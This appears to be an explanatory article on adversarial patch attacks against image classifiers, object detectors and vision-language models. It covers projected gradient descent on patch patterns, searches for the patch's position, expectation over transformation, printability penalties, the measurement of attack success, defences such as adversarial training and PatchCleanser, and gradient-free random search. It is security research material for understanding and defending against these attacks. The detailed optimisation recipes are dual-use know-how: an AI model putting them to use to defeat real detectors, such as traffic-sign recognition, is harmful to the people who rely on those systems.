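# Projected gradient descent and position search in physical adversarial patch attacks

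## Adversarial patches, projected gradient descent and attack success rates

An adversarial patch is a bounded, visible region of an image whose content an attacker has optimised to make a computer-vision model make a mistake. It can be a sticker on a road sign, a printed square on a shirt, or a pattern of light from a projector. Patches are a type of adversarial example, which is an input deliberately altered so that a neural network gives a wrong output. Most early adversarial examples changed every pixel of an image by an amount too small for a person to notice. A patch changes only one region, with no limit on how much the pixels there can change. It is conspicuous but practical, because an attacker can print it and put it in front of a camera without editing the image file.

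In the best-known early demonstration, Brown, Mané and colleagues photographed a banana on a table (*Adversarial Patch*, December 2017). A standard image classifier labelled the photograph "banana" with 97% confidence. After they placed a printed sticker on the table, the same classifier labelled the scene "toaster" with 99% confidence.

An attacker must choose an adversarial patch's pattern (its pixel values or colours) and its position in the image or scene, including scale and rotation if the attacker optimises those too. Attackers usually optimise the pattern with projected gradient descent (PGD), which works badly for position. A patch often loses part of its effect when it moves from software to the physical world, where the printer, camera and lighting also affect it. This loss is called the digital-to-physical gap.

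### What a patch does to a model's output

An image classifier takes a whole picture, assigns a probability to each class it has learned, and predicts the class with the highest probability. Brown and colleagues suspected that patches exploit this design. A photograph may show several things, but training counts only one label as correct, so the network learns to pick out the most salient item. An optimised patch can be more salient than any real object.

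Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019), in *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*, attacked YOLOv2, an object detector that lays a coarse grid over the image and predicts five boxes per cell. Each box has an objectness score (the probability that it holds any object) and a score for every class, and only boxes that score above a threshold count as detections. An attack can therefore try to lower either score or both. With a patch that lowered objectness, the detector still found 26% of the people it had found before. The figure was 39% with a patch that lowered the product of objectness and the "person" score, and 78% with one that lowered only the "person" score. Lowering the class score tended to make the detector label the person as something else instead of removing the box, and one of the patches came to look like a teddy bear.

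Vision-language models can locate objects by writing out the coordinates of a box, typically without a confidence score. In *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness*, Liang, Luo and Yuan (2026) digitally pasted patches onto pictures of people and compared six detectors with five small vision-language models. They sorted the failures into omission (no box), substitution (a box on the patch) and displacement (a box somewhere else). The conventional detectors mostly failed by omission. The three vision-language models that write coordinates as free text almost never omitted the box on images like those used to make the patches, but returned a well-formed box in the wrong place. Downstream software can detect a missing box more easily than a misplaced one.

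### Composition and objectives

Write x for the image, with every pixel value between 0 and 1, and p for the pattern. The mask m is a map with ones where the patch goes and zeros everywhere else. The patched image is

x′ = (1 − m) ⊙ x + m ⊙ p

where ⊙ means multiplication pixel by pixel. Rao, Stutz and Schiele (2020), in *Adversarial Training against Location-Optimized Adversarial Patches*, used this formula on small photographs and traffic signs, and *PASA-KV* (2026) uses the same one against models that control robots. The patch replaces the pixels under it entirely. Any patch therefore hides part of the scene, whatever its pattern, and this complicates the measurement of success.

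The attacker next needs a quantity to optimise. Let f(x′) be the model's output and L the cross-entropy loss, which for a given label is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to it. *PatchGuard* (2020) sets out the two standard objectives side by side:

- untargeted: choose p to maximise L(f(x′), y), where y is the true label;
- targeted: choose p to minimise L(f(x′), t), where t is a wrong label that the attacker has picked.

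An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong answer, while a targeted attack must produce a particular wrong answer. Targeted attacks are harder, and Wang, Yao and colleagues (2022) note in *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attack in Computer Vision* that this is especially so when the two classes lie far apart in the model's representation. Attacks on detectors commonly aim to make the object go undetected by minimising the object's highest score across all boxes.

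An image-specific patch has to work on only one image, while a universal patch has to work across many. In a white-box attack, the attacker can compute the model's gradients. In a black-box attack, the attacker sees only the outputs and must search by trial or make the patch on another model and hope that it transfers. These differences affect how a result should be interpreted. Brown and colleagues point out that changing one pixel of a tiny image can be enough for an untargeted, image-specific, white-box attack, while their own universal, targeted patch needed far more area.

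### Projected gradient descent on a patch

The gradient of the loss with respect to the pattern shows how a small change to each pixel would affect the loss. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) made repeated gradient steps the standard test of robustness. Its method, projected gradient descent (PGD), takes many small steps instead of the single large step used by the earlier fast gradient sign method. After each step, PGD returns the image to a set of allowed images. In that paper, the set contained only images that differed slightly from the original, so that the change stayed hard to see.

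For a patch, one round of PGD goes like this:

1. Build x′ from the current pattern, run the model and compute the loss.
2. Compute the gradient g of the loss with respect to p. Because p enters x′ only through m ⊙ p, the chain rule gives g = m ⊙ (gradient with respect to x′), which is zero outside the mask.
3. Take a signed step, p ← p + α · m ⊙ sign(g), where α is the step size. A targeted attack subtracts instead of adding.
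4. Clip: set every value above 1 to 1 and every value below 0 to 0.

The last step is projection, which replaces a point outside the allowed set with the nearest point inside it. Here each pixel can independently take any value from 0 to 1, and squared distance is a sum with one term per pixel, so clipping each pixel to that range gives the nearest allowed pattern. The narrow band used in the original method no longer applies, so the only limits on pixel values are those of the image format.

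A toy example with two patch pixels, a and b, shows the whole procedure. Let the margin be the score of the correct class minus the best score of any other class, so that the model errs once the margin drops below zero, and suppose that

margin = 0.8 − 0.6a + 0.4b

with both pixels starting at 0.5. Raising a lowers the margin, and so does lowering b. With steps of 0.3 the pattern moves to (0.8, 0.2). The next step would take it to (1.1, −0.1), and clipping brings it back to (1, 0). Now imagine a second position in the image where the weight on a is 0.9 and everything else is equal.

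| | a | b | Margin, first position | Margin, second position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.55 |
| After step 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.16 |
| After step 2 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.20 | −0.10 |

The attack fails at the first position, and more steps would not help because (1, 0) is already the best pattern within the pixel range. Without clipping, a third step would reach (1.4, −0.4) and give a margin of −0.2, so the attack would appear to succeed, but with colours that no image can contain. At the second position, (1, 0) causes an error.

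A real network is not linear, so the gradient changes as the pattern changes, and the attacker has to recompute it at every step. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. They tested faint changes to whole images, however, and PGD's reliability seems less settled for patches. Rao and colleagues trained a model to resist randomly placed patches and measured its robust test error, the share of test images that a model misclassifies either without an attack or under one. The error barely rose between 10 steps (16.4%) and 50 steps (16.8%), but it reached 57.2% after 1,000. A low error under a short attack may therefore reflect the attack's weakness more than the model's robustness.

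Many patch papers replace the signed step with Adam, a general-purpose optimiser that divides each pixel's gradient by a running record of its recent size. *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* (2025) shows that the signed step is the special case in which the record covers only the current step, because dividing each component of the gradient by the square root of its own square leaves only the sign. Adam also averages over past steps, and its steps shrink when a pixel's gradient keeps changing direction.

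Papers use the term PGD loosely. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Temporal Feature Networks for Object Detection* (2022) describes its method as PGD with unsigned gradients, using Adam. *InfraPatch* (2026), on infrared images, uses Adam, clips to [0,1] and sets gradients outside the mask to zero. *DRIFT* (2026), an attack on robot controllers, keeps the signed step. The traffic-sign benchmark *REAP* (2022) ran each of its attacks with both Adam and the signed step. In the software library SecML-Torch, the tutorial *Adversarial Patch Attacks* makes a small change to ordinary PGD by adding a mask constraint, and credits this variant to 2017 work on a humanoid robot's vision.

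### Why position needs a different search

In the toy example, the gradient with respect to a and b carried no information about the second position. A pixel value can change by a thousandth, with a correspondingly small change in the loss, but a patch on a pixel grid can only move by whole pixels. A shift of one pixel changes many mask entries from 0 to 1 or back and lines up every part of the pattern with a different part of the scene, so a gradient with respect to position is a poor guide to the loss at the new position.

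In *Generate (non-software) Bugs to Fool Classifiers*, Yakura, Akimoto and Sakuma (2019) searched for the patch's position without gradients. They had considered describing the placement with continuous parameters and differentiating through the operation that pastes the patch, but rejected this because the gradient is almost zero. A very small change in the parameters puts the patch in the same place, so the model's output doesn't change.

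*Generating Visually Realistic Adversarial Patch* (2023) treats choosing a position as an integer programming problem, notes that such problems are NP-complete, and uses a local search instead. For a single patch, this overstates the difficulty somewhat. A square of 50 pixels fits into an image of 224 by 224 pixels in 175 × 175 = 30,625 places, and a computer can try them all. But the ranking of those places depends on the pattern, which changes at every gradient step. Attackers therefore look for methods that need less computation, such as shifting the patch a little between gradient steps and keeping the shift if the loss improves.

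### Patterns that survive viewing and printing

A pattern that fools a model in one exact alignment often stops working when the camera moves. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, put the movement inside the optimisation. Their method, expectation over transformation (EOT), optimises the average result over random changes of view, scale, light and noise. Brown and colleagues adapted it to patches a few months later. Let A(p, x, l, r) be the image x with pattern p pasted at location l after a transformation r such as a rotation. The objective is then to

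choose p to maximise E[ log P(t | A(p, x, l, r)) ]

where P(t | …) is the probability that the model gives to the target label t, and E is the average over random images, locations and transformations. Nobody can compute that average exactly. At each step the attacker draws a handful of random cases, averages their losses and follows the gradient of this average.

This formula averages over positions, so the method looks for a pattern that works tolerably in most places, not for the place where a pattern works best. In the toy example, the pattern (1, 0) has an average margin of 0.05 over the two positions and succeeds in one of them.

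Athalye and colleagues tested EOT on whole images and on the surfaces of 3D objects. In simulation, altered images received the target label in 96.4% of random views on average, and altered 3D models in 83.4%. They then 3D-printed a turtle and a baseball and took 100 photographs of each. The classifier gave the turtle its target label, rifle, in 82% of photographs and the baseball its target label, espresso, in 59%. Counting any wrong label, it misclassified the turtle in 98% of photographs and the baseball in 90%. Robustness to a wider range of transformations generally required a larger change to the object.

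Brown and colleagues tested each patch size digitally on 400 random photographs, placing the patch at a random location in each. A picture of a real toaster, used as a control, did much worse than the optimised patches. The physical evidence is more limited. They showed the banana scene and a video but reported no success rate. The printed patch had some effect on a third-party image-recognition app whose model they could not access, but only when it filled a large part of the picture. They suggested that the colours might have limited its effect, because they had not optimised the patch for printing.

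Two penalties address the printing problem, and attackers commonly add both to the objective. The non-printability score measures how far the patch's colours lie from a list C of colours that a printer can supposedly reproduce. In the version of Thys and colleagues,

NPS(p) = sum over pixels i of [ min over c in C of |p(i) − c| ]

so a pixel costs nothing if it matches some colour on the list. The list is usually an assumption, though some researchers measure the printer's colours instead. Total variation penalises differences between neighbouring pixels:

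TV(p) = sum over i, j of √[ (p(i,j) − p(i+1,j))² + (p(i,j) − p(i,j+1))² ]

Noisy patterns, which a camera may blur, score higher than smooth ones. Liang and colleagues use averages instead of the sums, with squared distances in the first penalty and absolute differences in the second.

A smoothness penalty can weaken the attack. In the toy example, the best pattern is (1, 0), whose two pixels differ as much as possible. With a penalty of β·|a − b| and β above 0.4, the optimum jumps to (1, 1), where the margin at the first position is 0.6, hardly better than the initial 0.7.

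It is doubtful how much the penalties help in the physical world. *InfraPatch* includes total variation but does not treat it as evidence that the patch could be physically made. In *AdvScene*, Yuan and Zhang (2026) placed fixed patches in 3D reconstructions of real scenes and varied the camera. Modelling the viewing geometry in EOT widened the range of views in which a patch worked, while the two penalties mainly affected the patch's printability and smoothness.

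Yuan and Zhang also tested the usual shortcut of warping a flat patch in software and pasting it onto a photograph. They printed patches, attached them to seven objects and took about 305 pictures of each. The shortcut's overall prediction was fairly close, at 51.7% success against a measured 45.3%. But at less than a metre and more than 45 degrees off centre, it predicted 59.85%, while the measured rate was 0.19%. In most other distance and angle ranges it predicted too little success, so the errors partly cancelled in the average.

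### What counts as success

The attack success rate is how often the model fails with the patch, counting only the cases it handled correctly without the patch. *SAIPAS* (2025), a study of attacks on radar-image classifiers, defines this as the fooling rate. Not every paper uses that denominator, and many do not control for the area that a patch covers.

In an invented example, a car drives past a stop sign ten times, and its camera records 20 frames on each approach, 200 in all. With a clean sign, the detector misses the first two frames of every drive, when the sign is still small (20 misses). With a plain grey square on the sign, it misses the first five (50 misses). With an adversarial patch of the same size, it misses all 20 frames in four of the drives and only the first five in the other six (80 + 30 = 110 misses).

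| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| All failures with the patch | 110 / 200 frames | 55% |
| Failures with the patch minus failures with a clean sign | (110 − 20) / 200 | 45% |
| Attack success rate | 90 / 180 | 50% |
| Net attack success | 90 / 180 − 30 / 180 | 33% |
| Success only where the model copes with the grey square | 60 / 150 | 40% |
| One image per drive: the fourth frame | 10 / 10 | 100% |
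| One image per drive: the last frame | 4 / 10 | 40% |
| Drives in which the detector never finds the sign | 4 / 10 | 40% |

The 100% figure is the most misleading, because the grey square also scores 100% on the same images, so the net success is zero. Counting whole drives can also mislead. If the 110 misses were spread evenly, eleven to a drive, every result that counts all 200 frames would stay the same, but the detector would find the sign at some point on every drive, so the last figure would drop to zero. A detector's error rate cannot establish whether the car then stops, because that depends on the whole system.

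Yuan and Zhang use the subtraction in the second row and call it attack gain. It removes failures that would have happened anyway but not those caused by covering part of the object. Net attack success removes both by subtracting the rate for an unoptimised object of the same size. Liang and colleagues object that subtraction can understate an attack when the grey square alone causes many failures, and they prefer the measure in the fifth row, which they call the conditional attack success rate. Their objection seems right. In the example, both measures count the same 60 frames, but net success divides them by 180, which includes 30 frames where the grey square had already defeated the detector and the pattern could not cause a further failure. However, a reader can work out net success from two published rates, while the conditional rate requires results for each image.

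The controls vary between papers. Thys and colleagues used a patch of random noise. The detector still found 87% of people with this patch, so covering part of the body accounts for about 13 of the 74 percentage points by which their best patch lowered detection. *Suppress with a Patch* (2022) compares each patch with a white one of the same size in the same place. In tests with printed patches, *Breaking the Illusion* (2024) accepted a result only if the detector's confidence was at least 0.3 higher with a noise patch than with the adversarial one. For some objects, the largest patches failed this check because they hid too much of the object for any detector to find it.

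Success rates are harder to interpret on video, because neighbouring frames are nearly identical and the rate depends on how long the camera filmed from each position. *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (2025) argues that success rates over video frames do not allow a fair comparison between patches. It reports the detector's highest score in each frame, averaged over the frames, under a controlled set-up.

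Even in a single frame, measuring attack success requires a rule for what counts as a miss. Liang and colleagues count a miss when the overlap between the predicted and true boxes, divided by the total area they cover, is below 0.5. *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025) uses a stricter rule, under which even a slight overlap means the attack has failed, on the grounds that a driving system that still detects part of a pedestrian has not been fooled in a way that matters for safety. A patch that shifts the box halfway off a person therefore succeeds only under Liang and colleagues' rule.

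## Moving the patch between gradient steps

The simplest way to search for a position alongside PGD is to move the patch slightly after each gradient step and check whether the loss increases. Rao and colleagues used this method in a white-box, untargeted attack that computes a new pattern and position for every image. They wanted it mainly for defence, because a classifier trained on patches in the most damaging positions might resist patches anywhere.

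### One iteration with numbers

Each iteration starts with an ordinary PGD step on the pattern, with the patch at its current position. Then the attacker shifts the patch, with its new pattern, by two pixels up, down, left and right in turn, and computes the loss each time. If the highest of these four losses exceeds the loss from the start of the iteration, the patch moves to that position. Otherwise it stays put. The patch keeps its pattern when it moves, so the next gradient step starts from the same pixel values.

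Here is one iteration with invented losses:

| Position | Pattern | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Current position | before the gradient step | 1.20 |
| Two pixels up | after the step | 1.12 |
| Two pixels down | after the step | 1.31 |
| Two pixels left | after the step | 1.45 |
| Two pixels right | after the step | 1.26 |

The patch moves left. With cross-entropy as the loss, the probability of the true label has dropped from 30% to 23%.

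The search is a little crude in two ways. First, the attacker measured the loss of 1.20 before the gradient step and never measures the new pattern at the old position. If the loss there were 1.60, staying put would beat all four moves, but the patch would still go left. Second, the patch must stay out of the centre of the image, but the algorithm checks this only after picking a direction. If the move to the left would enter the centre, the patch doesn't move at all, even though going down or right would also have raised the loss. These flaws probably do limited damage, because the attack returns the patch with the highest loss from the whole run, not the last one.

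Each iteration of plain PGD needs one forward pass (running the image through the model to get the loss) and one backward pass (computing the gradient). Trying all four shifts raises the number of forward passes to five. A faster version tries one random direction per iteration and needs two forward passes. Both versions still need only one backward pass. As a rule of thumb, a backward pass takes about as long as two forward passes, so an iteration with all four shifts takes about 7/3 as long as a plain one.

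### Four ways to place a patch on a small image

Rao and colleagues tested the attack on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten classes, and on a German dataset of traffic signs in 43 classes. All images were 32 by 32 pixels, and the classifier was ResNet-20, a small standard network. The patches measured 8 by 8 pixels, or 6.25% of the image. They could not overlap the central 10 by 10 pixels, which the researchers assumed held the features that identify the object. Without this rule, a patch could significantly lower accuracy just by covering the object.

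The rule allows 336 of the 625 positions where such a patch would fit. Because the patch moves in steps of two pixels, a single run can reach only about a quarter of them.

The researchers compared a patch fixed near the top left corner, a patch fixed at a random position, and patches that start at a random position and are then moved by a search in one or four directions. They attacked each image 33 times from new random starts, with 30 runs of 100 iterations and 3 of 1,000, and counted an error if any run succeeded. The table gives the robust test error in per cent.

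| Model | Images | Fixed corner | Random position | One-direction search | Four-direction search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normally trained | CIFAR-10 | 99.9 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Normally trained | Traffic signs | 12.5 | 95.4 | 98.3 | 98.8 |
| Trained on randomly placed adversarial patches | CIFAR-10 | 51.0 | 60.9 | 61.5 | 63.3 |
| Trained on randomly placed adversarial patches | Traffic signs | 3.4 | 11.3 | 15.6 | 16.4 |

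Patch position hardly matters for the normally trained CIFAR-10 model, because a patch in the corner already makes the model misclassify almost every image. Position matters a great deal for traffic signs, where the normally trained model misclassifies 2.7% of images without a patch and a corner patch raises that by only about ten percentage points, probably because the corners of these pictures show mostly background.

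But most of the improvement on signs comes from moving the patch out of the corner rather than from the greedy search. Random positions bring the error to 95.4%, and the four-direction search adds 3.4 points. On the models trained against random patches, the search adds 2.4 points for CIFAR-10 and 5.1 for signs. The comparison gave every attack the same number of iterations, so the search used far more forward passes. With the same computing time, the random attack could have had more than twice as many restarts.

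A larger patch doesn't always make a moving attack stronger. On signs, the error dropped slightly when the patch reached 11 by 11 pixels, which Rao and colleagues attribute to restricted movement. The border around the protected centre is 11 pixels wide, so a patch of that size can only slide along the edge of the image.

### Restarts are a position search too

The random attack also searches over positions, because each restart draws a new one and only the most damaging run counts. Suppose an image is vulnerable at 10% of the allowed positions, and PGD always finds a working pattern there. Three random draws would hit a vulnerable position 27% of the time and 33 draws would hit one 97% of the time, so a greedy search could add little to an attack with 33 restarts.

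A weaker test on CIFAR-10, with 3 restarts of 50 iterations, fits this explanation. On the model trained with random patches, the four-direction search raised the error from 16.8% to 25.7%, an increase of 8.9 points, compared with 2.4 in the stronger test. On a model trained only with patches in the fixed corner, the increase was 13.1 points with 3 restarts and 3.0 with 33. The runs in the weaker test were also shorter, so the number of restarts may not explain the whole difference.

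The number of gradient steps at each position can matter more than the number of positions. Three runs of 1,000 iterations and thirty runs of 100 take the same number of steps in total, but the thirty runs cover ten times as many positions. With random positions and no shifts, the three long runs produced an error of 57.2% on the CIFAR-10 model trained with random patches, while the thirty short runs produced 33.0%. On the model trained with corner patches, the errors were close, at 73.9% and 71.2%. That model was trained against adversarial patches only in the corner, so trying many positions helped even with few steps at each. The random-patch model was trained against patches along the whole border, so improving the pattern helped more than trying more positions.

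Rao and colleagues also mapped where the patch ended up in 1,000 runs of the four-direction search. The patch could cause an error at nearly every location on the normally trained model. On the models trained with adversarial patches, it could do so at only a few locations, and many of the places it moved to caused no error. A shift that raises the loss may still leave the true label with the highest score. The maps probably understate the vulnerable area because each run lasted only ten iterations and longer attacks were much stronger.

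### Training on relocated patches

Adversarial training means attacking the model while it learns and including the attacked images in the training data. Here, half of each batch was clean and half carried patches. With w for the model's weights, the aim is to

choose w to minimise E[ max over m, p of L(f(x′), y) ] + E[ L(f(x), y) ]

where x′ is the patched image. The attack only approximates the inner maximum. During training it ran once per image, usually for 25 iterations.

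The next table shows how models trained in different ways performed against the four-direction attack with all 33 restarts. The second column gives the number of forward passes that the attacker's search needed for each training image.

| Training | Forward passes | Robust test error, CIFAR-10 (%) | Robust test error, signs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No patches | 0 | 100.0 | 98.8 |
| Patches of random pixel values | 0 | 99.9 | 79.9 |
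| Random position, 25 iterations | 25 | 63.3 | 16.4 |
| One-direction search, 25 iterations | 50 | 62.8 | 10.4 |
| Four-direction search, 25 iterations | 125 | 45.1 | 10.6 |
| Random position, 50 iterations | 50 | 35.7 | 20.0 |
| Four-direction search, 10 iterations | 50 | 56.5 | 23.2 |

Training with the four-direction search for 25 iterations cut the error on patched CIFAR-10 images from 100% to 45.1%. The error on clean images also fell, from 9.7% to 8.8%, and on clean images of signs it stayed at 2.7%. By contrast, adversarial training against faint changes to whole images tends to make a model worse on clean ones. Rao and colleagues suggest that patched images are different enough from clean ones that training on them doesn't reduce accuracy on clean images.

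Patches of random pixel values gave almost no protection on CIFAR-10, so the model had to train on optimised patterns. But on signs, position may matter more than pattern. Under the random-position attack, a model trained with optimised patches in the fixed corner misclassified 85.6% of signs, while the model trained with random pixel values in random positions misclassified 69.2%.

Of the three rows in the table that use 50 forward passes, random placement trained the best model on CIFAR-10 and the one-direction search trained the best one on signs. This comparison is somewhat unfair to the searches because it ignores backward passes. The random attack took 50 gradient steps, while the four-direction search took only 10. If a backward pass takes as long as two forward passes, the four-direction search could run about 21 iterations in the same computing time as the random attack. The CIFAR-10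 result still holds after this correction, since even 25 iterations of that search trained a model with a higher error (45.1%) than 50 iterations at random positions (35.7%). On signs, the correction reverses the order of the two methods, with errors of 10.6% for the four-direction search and 20.0% for random placement. The researchers trained one model per setting, so differences of a few points could be chance.

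Training with the four-direction search also helped against universal patches. With a patch optimised across 1,000 CIFAR-10 images to produce one chosen class, the normally trained model had an error of 74.8%. The model trained with the search had an error of 9.1%, about the same as on clean images.

Testing shifted patch positions takes a lot of computation in object detection, where an image may contain many objects, each of which could carry a patch. *PBCAT* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) therefore places a patch at random on each object during training, divides it into smaller squares and keeps the half with the largest average gradients. This takes one forward and backward pass per step. In *Distributional Modeling for Location-Aware Adversarial Patches* (Wei, Ruan and colleagues, 2023), the attacker learns a distribution of harmful positions instead of a single best one, and the defender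 trains on samples from it.

Rao and colleagues did not print their patches. They optimized each patch for a single image, without EOT, so their error rates don't indicate how well the patches would work in the physical world.

### Separating the position from the pixels

An attacker can also choose the patch's position before running PGD. Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik (2019), in *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification*, slid a plain grey rectangle over the image, kept the position with the highest loss and then ran PGD inside it. On a traffic-sign image of 32 by 32 pixels, a 7 by 7 square has 676 possible positions, and each needs a forward pass. A faster version tried only the ten positions where the image's gradient was largest.

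The search finds where a grey rectangle does the most harm, but an optimised pattern may do more harm elsewhere. Training with this approach still worked well. On 40 images of stop signs with simulated stickers, a model trained with the full search kept more than 90% accuracy, and one trained with the faster search kept about 85%. Models trained against faint changes to the whole image stayed below 50% under the stronger attacks. But on clean images, accuracy across all sign classes dropped from almost 99% to about 95%.

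Other attacks factorise the patch into a mask and a pattern and use gradients to update both. Zhong and Liu (2024), in *Sparse-PGD*, give every possible position a score and put the patch where the score is highest. At each iteration, they adjust the scores by using the gradient to estimate how the loss would change if a little of the pattern showed through at each other position. The patch moves only when another position has the highest score, and it can jump to the far side of the image. If it stays in one place for too long without success, the attack resets the scores at random. In effect, the pattern covers the whole image and the mask uncovers one part of it, so the patch doesn't keep the same pixels when it moves, unlike in the greedy search.

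Zhong and Liu compared this attack with that of Rao and colleagues on CIFAR-10, using 5 by 5 patches. On a model that they had trained to resist such patches, accuracy was 73.1% under the greedy shifts and 56.0% under their own attack, so testing only with greedy shifts would have overstated the model's robustness by about 17 points. The gradient-guided mask alone wasn't enough to make the attack stronger. A second version, which updated the pattern outside the visible patch as well, left accuracy at 73.3%, and a black-box random search left it at 72.9%. These results fit the general objection in *CertMask* (2025) that defences tested only against particular attacks have no formal guarantee and often fail against stronger ones.

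### Location and shape first, pixels second

*DorPatch* (He, Ma and colleagues, Network and Distributed System Security Symposium, 2024) factorises the patch for a different purpose, to defeat PatchCleanser, a defence that does offer a guarantee. PatchCleanser covers part of the image with a blank square, at many positions in turn, and compares the model's predictions. If the square is large enough, it hides the whole patch at one of these positions. When the predictions agree under every pair of squares, PatchCleanser certifies the result, which means that no single patch small enough to fit under a square could have changed it.

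The attack avoids this by splitting the patch into scattered pieces that no one square can hide. It proceeds in two stages:

1. Let every mask value lie anywhere between 0 and 1, so that the patched image becomes a blend of the original and the pattern. If a pixel is 0.2 in the image and 0.8 in the pattern, a mask value of 0.50 gives 0.500 and a value of 0.51 gives 0.506. A small change in the mask now makes a small change in the image, so the mask has a useful gradient. Optimise the mask and the pattern together, then divide the image into squares of 7 by 7 pixels and add up the mask values in each. Keep the squares with the highest totals until they fill the allowed area. Set the mask to 1 there and to 0 everywhere else.
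2. Fix this mask and optimise only the pixel values inside it.

The second stage is necessary because rounding the mask changes the image. Faint pieces of the patch disappear and half-transparent ones become solid, so a pattern that worked when blended into the image may stop working. The second stage can adjust the pixel values to compensate, but it can't change the pixels' positions.

Several additions to the objective shape the first stage. The most important penalty is

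sum over squares k of √( sum of m² over the pixels in square k )

which pushes whole squares towards zero, so that the attacker gets pieces large enough to cut out and stick on. Another penalty spreads the pieces evenly over the image. At every iteration, the attack also blanks out random parts of the picture in 128 copies and optimises the patch across all of them, so that it keeps working when PatchCleanser hides some of its pieces.

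He and colleagues ran each attack on 1,000 images that the model had classified correctly. On photographs from ImageNet, a large standard image collection, with patches covering 3% of the image, accuracy without a defence was 4.4% under their scattered patches and 4.7% under Rao and colleagues' single movable patch. With PatchCleanser's smallest square, accuracy was 10.2% under the scattered patches and 89.5% under the movable one. PatchCleanser certified a wrong label for 49.8% of the images with scattered patches, and for 87.1% when the patches covered 12% of the image.

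PatchCleanser's guarantee covers only a patch that fits under one square, so these figures do not refute it. He and colleagues argue that assuming a single such patch is unrealistic, because nothing stops an attacker from sticking several pieces on an object. That seems right, but it means their result shows more about the defence's assumptions than about the benefit of optimising position. Their ablations support this reading. Without the random blanking, accuracy under PatchCleanser returned to between 86.7% and 89.8%, even though the attack still optimised the mask. They did not test scattered pieces in random places, so how much the optimised locations contribute remains unknown.

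They compared their two stages with an existing method that alternates between updating the mask and updating the pixels. When the patch covered 12% of the image, both methods left accuracy under PatchCleanser at 2.5% or less. But with the smallest square, PatchCleanser certified a wrong label for 87.1% of the images from the two-stage method and 58.0% of those from the alternating one. The alternating method had more variables and settings to balance, which may explain why it did worse.

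Adversarial training offered some protection, but only against small patches. When He and colleagues attacked a CIFAR-10 model trained with the rectangle method of Wu and colleagues, its accuracy was 64.7% with the scattered patch covering 1.5% of the image, compared with 11.9% for a normally trained model. When the patch covered 12% of the image, both models' accuracy was below 1%.

Unlike Rao and colleagues, He and colleagues also tested their attack with a camera. They printed two ImageNet photographs of street signs, fixed them to a wall, and glued on the pieces of a printed patch covering 12% of the image. For this test they optimised the patches with EOT over small changes in position, scale, perspective, colour and blur. They filmed the prints with a phone from 0.4 and 0.7 metres, at angles of up to 30 degrees and in varied light, and took 1,000 frames for each test. Accuracy was 100%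 without a patch and 0% with one, and the PatchCleanser defence raised accuracy on the patched prints to 2.4% at most. With a single-piece patch made by an earlier method, accuracy was 16.0% without the defence and between 66.4% and 91.4% with it.

These numbers show no digital-to-physical gap, but the test was easy. It used two flat photographs at close range, and the 1,000 film frames are far from independent trials. The researchers also did not film unoptimised stickers of the same shape, so net attack success is unknown. The scattered patch took about 30 minutes to prepare, mostly for cutting, while the single piece took 5. The attack also depended heavily on access to the model. In a digital test with patches covering 6% of the image, only 45.3% of those optimised on one network also fooled another.

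## Searching position and pattern without gradients

A black-box attacker cannot run PGD on the target model, because PGD needs the model's gradients. The attacker can run PGD on another model instead, but the resulting patch can fail completely on the target. In *Sparse-RS*, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2022) used PGD to make universal, targeted patches for VGG, a standard image classifier. On new images, the patches produced the target label 99.6% of the time on VGG and 0.0% on ResNet, another standard classifier.

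An attacker can instead query the target itself by submitting a patched image, reading the output, changing the patch and trying again. Queries take time, may cost money and may run into rate limits, so researchers set a query budget, the maximum number of queries an attack may make per image. Most of these attacks need the model's scores, because a score shows whether a failed attempt came closer than the last one. *Query-Efficient Decision-based Black-Box Patch Attack* (2023) uses an evolutionary search that needs only the predicted label.

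With scores, an attacker can still run a version of PGD by estimating the gradient. The attacker picks a random direction s, adds a small multiple η of it to the pattern, queries the model, and then does the same with the multiple subtracted. The estimate is

g ≈ [L(p + ηs) − L(p − ηs)] / (2η) · s

summed over several random directions. Each direction costs two queries and gives only the slope along that direction, while a single backward pass gives the slope for every pixel.

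### Random search

Sparse-RS drops gradients altogether. It is a general method for attacks that change only part of an image, and Patch-RS is its version for a single square patch. An untargeted attack goes like this:

1. Fill the patch with randomly coloured squares, place it on the image and query the model. Record the margin between the correct class and its closest rival.
2. Propose one change. Four times out of five, recolour a random square inside the patch. The fifth time, shift the whole patch by a random distance horizontally and vertically.
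3. Query the model with the changed patch. Keep the change if the margin dropped, and otherwise undo it.
4. Repeat until the margin is below zero or the budget runs out, making the proposals smaller as the attack goes on.

In a targeted attack, the quantity to minimise is the cross-entropy for the target class, and only every tenth proposal is a shift.

Here are the first few queries of an attack, with invented margins:

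| Query | Proposal | Margin | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Starting patch | 2.1 | |
| 2 | Recolour a square | 2.4 | Undo |
| 3 | Recolour a square | 1.8 | Keep |
| 4 | Recolour a square | 1.9 | Undo |
| 5 | Recolour a square | 1.5 | Keep |
| 6 | Shift 60 pixels right and 35 up | 1.1 | Keep |

The change tested in query 4 improved on the starting patch but not on the best patch so far, so the attacker undid it. Comparing against the best patch so far avoids a flaw in the greedy search from the previous section, which compared its moves with a loss measured before the latest gradient step.

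On a 224 by 224 pixel image, the first shifts can be up to 168 pixels in each direction, so the patch can cross most of the image in one move. The limit then drops steadily to zero at the end of the budget. For a 20 by 20 pixel patch, the recoloured squares start about 13 pixels wide and shrink to single pixels, and the last proposals change only one colour channel of one pixel. Croce and colleagues compare this to reducing the step size in gradient descent, where large steps make quick progress early and small ones refine a nearly finished solution.

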